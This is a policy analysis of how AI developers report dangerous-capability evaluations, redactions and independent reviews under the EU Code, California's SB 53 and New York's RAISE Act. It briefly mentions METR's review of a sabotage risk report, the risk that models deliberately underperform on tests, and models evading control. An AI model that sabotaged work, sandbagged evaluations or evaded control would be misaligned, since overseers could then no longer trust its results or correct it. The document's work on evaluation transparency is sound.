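*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company should get whatever they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. The company could redact sensitive passages from the public report, but the evaluators would say whether the missing material affects their conclusions.

### Too little time before release

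There is some evidence that testing is rushed. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times for outside evaluators. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The list also omits models for which nobody published a time. These are some of the entries:

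| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
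| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says that assessing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. None of these tests lasted that long. The list also includes a longer exercise, in which red-teamers had roughly ten weeks before GPT-4o's launch in 2024.

Short deadlines can leave the public with no assessment. Apollo Research had early versions of Opus 4.6 for less than two weeks before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

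A lack of time could explain weak elicitation, a single run instead of several, or the absence of a human baseline for a new test. It is a weaker reason for leaving out details of completed work, because a developer that has the results can add the number of questions and a confidence interval in minutes. Developers can also collect expert scores before a model exists and reuse them for later models.

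Lack of time is an even weaker excuse after release, because developers can and do revise their cards. They also choose the release date, so STREAM asks them to state how long the responsible staff had to consider the results. In its sample answer, a fictional company finishes testing in December, gives the team two weeks in January to reach a recommendation, and releases the model ten days later.

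### Redacted examples

McCaslin and colleagues show what STREAM would accept with a sample question and answer in which the pathogen and the details of its modification are blacked out. Readers can still see what kinds of information the answer must contain and how much text is missing, which is about 600 words of protocol steps and about 450 words of containment procedures. They are also told that the question is of about average difficulty for the test, which matters because a developer could otherwise print an unusually easy or hard one.

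The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. All three reports in the 2025 audit left out example questions, so they followed neither the Forum's advice nor STREAM's.

### Attestation by an independent party

Redaction doesn't help when the sensitive part is what a reader needs to check, such as the method for getting past a model's refusals. In these cases, STREAM accepts an attestation, a statement by an independent party that it has seen the withheld details and found them sound. The developer must say in its report that it shared those details, for example with a government AI security institute. For elicitation, Reed and colleagues suggest that the outside party confirm the testers followed best practice.

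METR conducted a review of this kind in 2026, though it concerned sabotage by the model rather than biology. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on Opus 4.6, including five passages redacted from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they are fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affect any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

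Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR broadly accepted these reasons. It thought that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic, and that the public would have learned little about the risk from them. It added that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions.

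However, METR (2026) published the review on March 12, five weeks after the model's release, so the review could not have informed the release decision.

A second METR review shows that an outsider with private evidence can catch errors in a developer's public claims. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told METR privately that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR called the public description inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

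METR also found that the lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", so even a unanimous answer would have left much doubt. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. A one-line attestation that the conclusion was sound would have left this out. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the other evidence private. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it redacted nothing.

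OpenAI has tried something closer to an attestation of elicitation. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them in biology and hacking. Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final fine-tuning process in response, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the reviewers also saw earlier drafts of the risk assessment. They still had to trust that OpenAI's records were complete.

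### What could be published about a secret test

Anthropic ran a 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge on Claude Opus 4. The test is a hard case for disclosure because almost any of its questions might be dangerous to print. The system card describes it in about a page. Reed and colleagues, who credit the test to the consulting firm Deloitte, say readers can't tell whether it requires broad summaries or fine technical detail, or whether the questions have clear criteria for success. The table shows one way to divide the information.

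| Detail | Safe to publish | For an independent reviewer only |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The shares of questions on facts and on planning; one heavily redacted question | The full questions and answer key |
| Elicitation | Model version, number of refusals, tools, attempts, token limit, and the prompt with a blank for the question | Techniques for getting past refusals |
| Baseline | The experts' number, field, time limit, resources and scores | Nothing |
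| Sample size | 33 questions, and the number of runs | Nothing |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and results listed by question number | Results for each step towards a weapon |

The last entry is private because a breakdown by step could show an attacker where the model would be most useful.

In an invented example, the model answers 24 of the 33 questions correctly, or 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 85%. Eight microbiologists with internet access average 60%. Their average falls inside that interval, so the test doesn't establish that the model is better than a typical expert. Readers could work this out without learning anything about how to make a weapon.

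### Omissions that none of these reasons covers

Secrecy is a poor explanation for a missing sample size or margin of error. An attacker or a rival would gain almost nothing from knowing the number of questions in OpenAI's tacit knowledge test for GPT-5.5 or the margins of error on its scores. OpenAI could have reported both from the results it already had.

The same is true of the answer format, the number of attempts behind a pass@k score, the experts' qualifications and whether the tested model was the released one. Withholding token limits is also hard to justify, since OpenAI published the UK AI Security Institute's limits in the same card.

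Developers could also say when they are withholding something on purpose. Anthropic labelled each redaction in its sabotage report with a reason, and METR could then say whether it agreed. Without such labels in a system card, readers can't tell whether a missing detail was withheld deliberately or left out by mistake.

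## What laws and proposed standards would require

European rules require developers to give a regulator most of the details missing from system cards, but the public may see only a summary. California and New York require public reports on catastrophic risk but let developers decide how much detail to include.

### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees a strong incentive in the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Under the Code's own wording, however, adherence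 is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, by the time they release a model. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks. For each evaluation, the company must describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human baselines. It must also provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

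Readers could use these samples to answer questions that a card leaves open, such as why GPT-5.5 scored so far below chance on OpenAI's protein binding test. Five random answers would almost certainly all be failures, and would probably show the cause. Random selection also prevents a company from choosing flattering examples.

The Code sets requirements for the tests as well as the report. Under Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3, evaluations must be valid, reproducible and at least state of the art. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

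California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. A system card can serve as this report, which must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

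New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The transparency report requirement in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's almost word for word.

| | EU Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
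|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations |
| Public report | High-level summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Summaries of risk assessments and results, from companies with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
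| Regulator only | Full Model Report | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule |
| Redaction | In the regulator's copy, only where national security law requires it | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation | Same as California |
| Serious incidents | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
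| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The European dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. An earlier version of the bill allowed a $10 million penalty, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

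The American laws also cover less of what system cards test. They define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that makes a human hacker far more effective might therefore fall outside it. Neither law names the automation of AI research, though it could be relevant to what they say about models evading control. The European Code covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, as well as harmful manipulation.

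### Which test details the rules cover

This table compares the rules with STREAM and with the 2026 guidance on automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Detail | EU, report to regulator | EU, public summary | SB 53 and RAISE, public report | STREAM | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes, including settings tried and rejected |
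| Human baseline | Yes, where applicable | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, or a reason for having none | Recommended for some purposes |
| Sample size | Only as an example of rigour | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Advice on choosing it |
| Uncertainty | Only through examples of rigour | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Falsification conditions | In part | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | No; interpretation is out of scope |

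California's legislators wrote in their findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. But the duties they enacted don't include a standard format, and developers are "encouraged, but not required" to follow industry best practice. A card could leave out every detail in the first column of the table and still comply, and the two pages on biology in xAI's card for Grok 4.1 may well be enough to do so.

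The redaction rules are weaker than they look for the same reason. A company that blacks out a passage must describe what it removed, give its reasons and keep the original for five years. These requirements don't apply to information the company never put in its summary, such as the number of questions.

Even the report to the European regulator has only loose statistical requirements. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance as examples of ways to show that a test is sound, so a company could rely on others. The AI Office can ask for more detail, so this gap matters less than it would in a public report.

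The European rule on falsification also differs from STREAM's. It requires a company to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The company could answer that a new jailbreak would undermine the case, without disclosing how many more failed tests would have changed the rating before release. However, the Code also requires measurable risk tiers for the main dangers, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a company defines these tiers well, the regulator should be able to work out much of the undisclosed information.

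The network's guidance is more precise about testing but places no duty on developers. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it leaves agent tasks and human uplift studies to other documents. It calls preregistration best practice. Evaluators who preregister agree on the experiments and draft the report before they start working with the model, which would make it harder to choose a convenient interpretation of the results afterwards.

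One member of the network, Canada's industry ministry (ISED), goes further on uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, covering the scores expected with a different set of similar questions. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, it gives a range of 74% to 89%. STREAM accepts a margin that covers only repeated runs, which could be fixed by adding one sentence with ISED's definition.

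### Reporting since the duties began

These laws should have their clearest effect on when companies publish system cards. Before SB 53 took effect, the cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out late, and GPT-4.1 was released without one. Some of the companies' explanations would be harder to defend now.

Google called its release experimental. SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption would be hard to claim for a model open to free users. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The law now defines that term by the computation used to train a model, including any earlier model it is based on. A model is therefore not exempt just because it is weaker than the company's best, although outsiders may not know whether its training computation exceeds the threshold.

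In Europe, a company can skip the public summary if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different risk scenario. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 could succeed under this rule. The company would have to justify it to the AI Office, but the public might still see no scores.

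There is less evidence that the laws have changed what system cards contain. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published almost four months after California's SB 53 took effect, still omitted the number of questions in some tests and gave no confidence intervals in the text for OpenAI's own dangerous capability results. Neither SB 53 nor the public part of the European Code clearly requires these details, so their absence does not suggest a breach. OpenAI's separate governance framework, which addresses both sets of rules, is better evidence that the laws have affected the company's documentation.

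Meta's reporting improved more than any other company's between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, even though Meta had refused to sign the Code. SB 53 may have contributed, though Meta's report contains far more than that law requires. Criticism, competition and the models' growing abilities could also have contributed.

The Future of Life Institute compared the Code's rule on elicitation with what eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies, had reported in 2025. Outside groups can make this comparison whether or not a developer has signed the Code.

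The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, as an example rather than a fixed minimum. AEF-1 uses the same figure. The UK AI Security Institute had far less time to test Claude Opus 4.6, as did SecureBio with GPT-5.5, though the companies' own teams may have had longer.

At least one group, the watchdog Midas Project, has publicly accused a developer of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Nobody seems to have made a comparable accusation over a missing baseline or sample size. There seem to have been no public penalties under either the Californian or the European rules, though the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only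 four months.

### What CONSORT achieved in medicine

Medical researchers have had a reporting standard for randomised trials since 1996. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what to include when writing up a trial, such as how the researchers decided on the number of patients and assigned them to groups. Like STREAM, it does not prescribe how to design the study.

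A 2012 Cochrane review led by Lucy Turner combined 50 evaluations of the CONSORT reporting standard, covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more completely reported on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five, including sample size. The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which prevents the people enrolling patients from foreseeing which treatment the next patient will get. Researchers described it adequately in 45% of trials in endorsing journals and 22% of trials elsewhere.

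The checklist's own effect was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because journals chose whether to endorse it, and careful journals may have been more likely to do so. Even in the endorsing journals, more than half of the trial reports did not adequately describe a basic safeguard against bias.

A later project showed that journals can endorse a reporting standard without enforcing it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals that all endorsed CONSORT. They compared the outcomes each trial reported with those its researchers had promised to measure. For 58 trials, they found discrepancies serious enough to send the journal a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the letters.

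This failure is relevant to falsification conditions. The researchers had written down in advance what would count as a result, but most reported something different. An AI developer that registers its thresholds in advance will need someone to compare them with the final system card.

Without outside checks, AI developers would probably comply with reporting standards less than medical researchers do, because a journal can refuse to publish an incomplete paper, but no editor can reject an incomplete system card. There are far fewer system cards than medical trials, however. The experts who led drafting of the European safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Three people audited the biology tests in three model reports, so a small permanent team could check every major card soon after release.

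### Standard reports with a free choice of tests

The case for standardising reports but not tests is that tests change quickly, while readers need the same basic facts about any test, such as the model version and sample size. Within about a year, developers dropped hacking challenges that had become too easy and introduced simulated laboratory work. A rule that required specific tests would also encourage developers to train models for them.

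Reporting these facts costs very little. Running a new uplift study costs much more, so regulators need a stronger argument to require one.

#### Complete forms and weak tests

A developer could fill in every field for a test that measures nothing useful. This is a serious objection if a regulator or customer treats a complete form as a pass. A badly designed trial can likewise satisfy the CONSORT checklist.

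But complete reports also make weak tests easier to spot. For example, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's published baseline and threshold to show that one of the company's warning levels might be unreachable.

Some weaknesses would remain under any reporting form. A sample size doesn't show whether the questions resemble the obstacles an attacker faces. A sample question and the developer's reasons for choosing the test help, but a specialist still has to judge them. A standard should therefore separate completeness from quality, and an audit should never treat the number of completed fields as a safety score.

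#### Comparable reports and comparable tests

Critics can also point out that a standard form will not make different tests comparable. Suppose one company uses single-answer virology questions and another uses the harder multiple-response version. With full disclosure, readers would know not to compare the scores, but they still wouldn't know which model is more capable.

Some purposes therefore require a common test. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but they may need different prompts and settings to get each model's best performance. Developers could run one shared test in each subject in this way, report their elicitation methods in full, and use any other tests they liked.

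The shared tests would need frequent replacement, as Cybench does now. An outside body could hold the questions privately, and ISED considers independent organisations such as the network's members well suited to that role. Without such a body, letting developers choose their tests is probably better than requiring a benchmark that nobody can keep up to date.

#### Standards that outlast the practice

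Testing is still immature, so a detailed standard could entrench current practices. STREAM's first version already fits some new tests poorly. ISED warns that rigid approaches can encourage gaming or limit innovation, but still expects wider use of report templates.

CONSORT's history is somewhat reassuring about the basic fields, but less so about the speed of revision. It has gone through three revisions, but 15 years passed between the 2010 and 2025 versions. The chairs of the European drafting groups recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. That interval is reasonable for a rule about reporting sample sizes but too long for instructions on how to elicit hacking ability, which may be out of date after a few model releases.

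### Fixed fields and supplements by subject

Principles are easier to keep up to date than fixed fields, but also easier to satisfy with vague text. A company can claim that its elicitation was "state of the art" without mentioning a token limit. Fixed fields work best for facts that apply to every test, and principles work best for the choice of tests and the argument from results to risk.

CONSORT uses a similar arrangement, with a general checklist and extensions for particular kinds of trial. For system cards, the division might look like this:

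| Part of the report | Fields |
|---|---|
| Every test | Model version and whether it was the released one; number of items; attempts and scoring rule; token or time limit; comparison score and its source; confidence interval and what it covers; results that would have changed the conclusion |
| Biology and chemistry | Answer format; refusals; experts' field and working conditions; one redacted question |
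| Hacking | Scaffold and tools; any human help; success on a single attempt as well as several; results at two or more computing budgets |
| AI research | Performance of comparable engineers; wording and response rate of any staff survey; estimated speed-up, with a range |
| Human uplift studies | Size and background of each group; time allowed; spread of scores; how closely the task resembles the real one |

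A short common section, followed by separate sections for each subject, would keep important details that a single standard for all subjects would miss. It would also define the common fields once, whereas separate standards would repeat them and could define them differently. A developer could put the common section in one table, even in a six-page card.

Some fields will not apply to every test, such as a human baseline for OpenAI's DNA design test. The form should let a developer write "none" and give a reason, as STREAM does, so readers can tell a deliberate choice from an oversight.

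### Public reports and confidential ones

Sending the full evidence to a regulator protects dangerous information better than publishing it does, and lets the regulator see what companies redact from public reports. But the public then depends on the regulator's staff to find mistakes. The chairs of the European drafting groups thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people, and worried that it had too little capacity to follow technical developments.

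Outside readers without special access noticed that Google had left out expert scores, that OpenAI's substitutes for a laboratory test were weak, and that Anthropic's threshold was above the apparent maximum. If developers sent these details only to a regulator, outside readers could not catch such problems. The common fields should be public because they reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, while full prompts, jailbreaks and most test questions can go to the regulator.

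ISED recommends a similar division of information among the public, trusted bodies and developers, with transparency as the default. The European Code provides for confidential reporting but calls for too little public disclosure. The American laws require public reports but don't require developers to send the underlying evidence to a regulator.

The Code does allow for independent checking after release. Companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Companies normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If companies comply, evaluators could repeat some of the tests in a card with better access than ordinary customers have.

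#### Models used only inside the company

A public system card comes too late to inform outsiders about a model that a company's staff already use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. California normally requires a summary every three months, so a company could use a model internally for nearly that long and release it before the next summary was due.

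Maheshwari and colleagues propose that companies write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would make the rules more useful, since a quarterly summary can miss the period when the newest model is least understood. Their guide offers one format that would suit California, New York and the EU, so companies wouldn't have to write three versions. Some indicators, such as those on insider threats, are mainly for regulators.

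California legislators originally planned to make internal-use assessments public, but amended the bill so that companies would submit them confidentially. Confidentiality is easier to defend for these assessments than for those of released models, because they might describe weaknesses in systems that the company has not yet secured. But it also means that nobody outside government can check whether the summaries contain enough detail.

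### Making a voluntary standard binding

A voluntary standard can change quickly, and developers can try it before a legislature makes it compulsory. But companies with little to report have the least reason to adopt it. Even the relatively open developers audited against STREAM fell well short of its criteria.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. They can face a penalty if they fail to follow their own framework. If a company committed in its framework to report every biology test according to STREAM, an incomplete report could violate state law without the legislature having to write any technical criteria.

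The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less, and in vaguer terms, because a precise commitment exposes them to penalties. Vague wording leaves room for argument, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so voluntary adoption is likely to work only if customers, investors or regulators penalise vagueness too.

New York may be able to act more directly, because the RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical, but New York's text adds that developers must describe their frameworks "in detail". The office could try to define what counts as enough detail, though a company might challenge rules that went well beyond the statute.

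Binding reporting rules would still not establish whether a model is safe enough to release. This is the main complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that considers transparency alone insufficient. The European Code goes further, because signatories commit to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they largely write the criteria themselves. A regulator would need the baselines, sample sizes and margins of error to challenge a company's judgement, so stricter safety rules would make good reporting more necessary.
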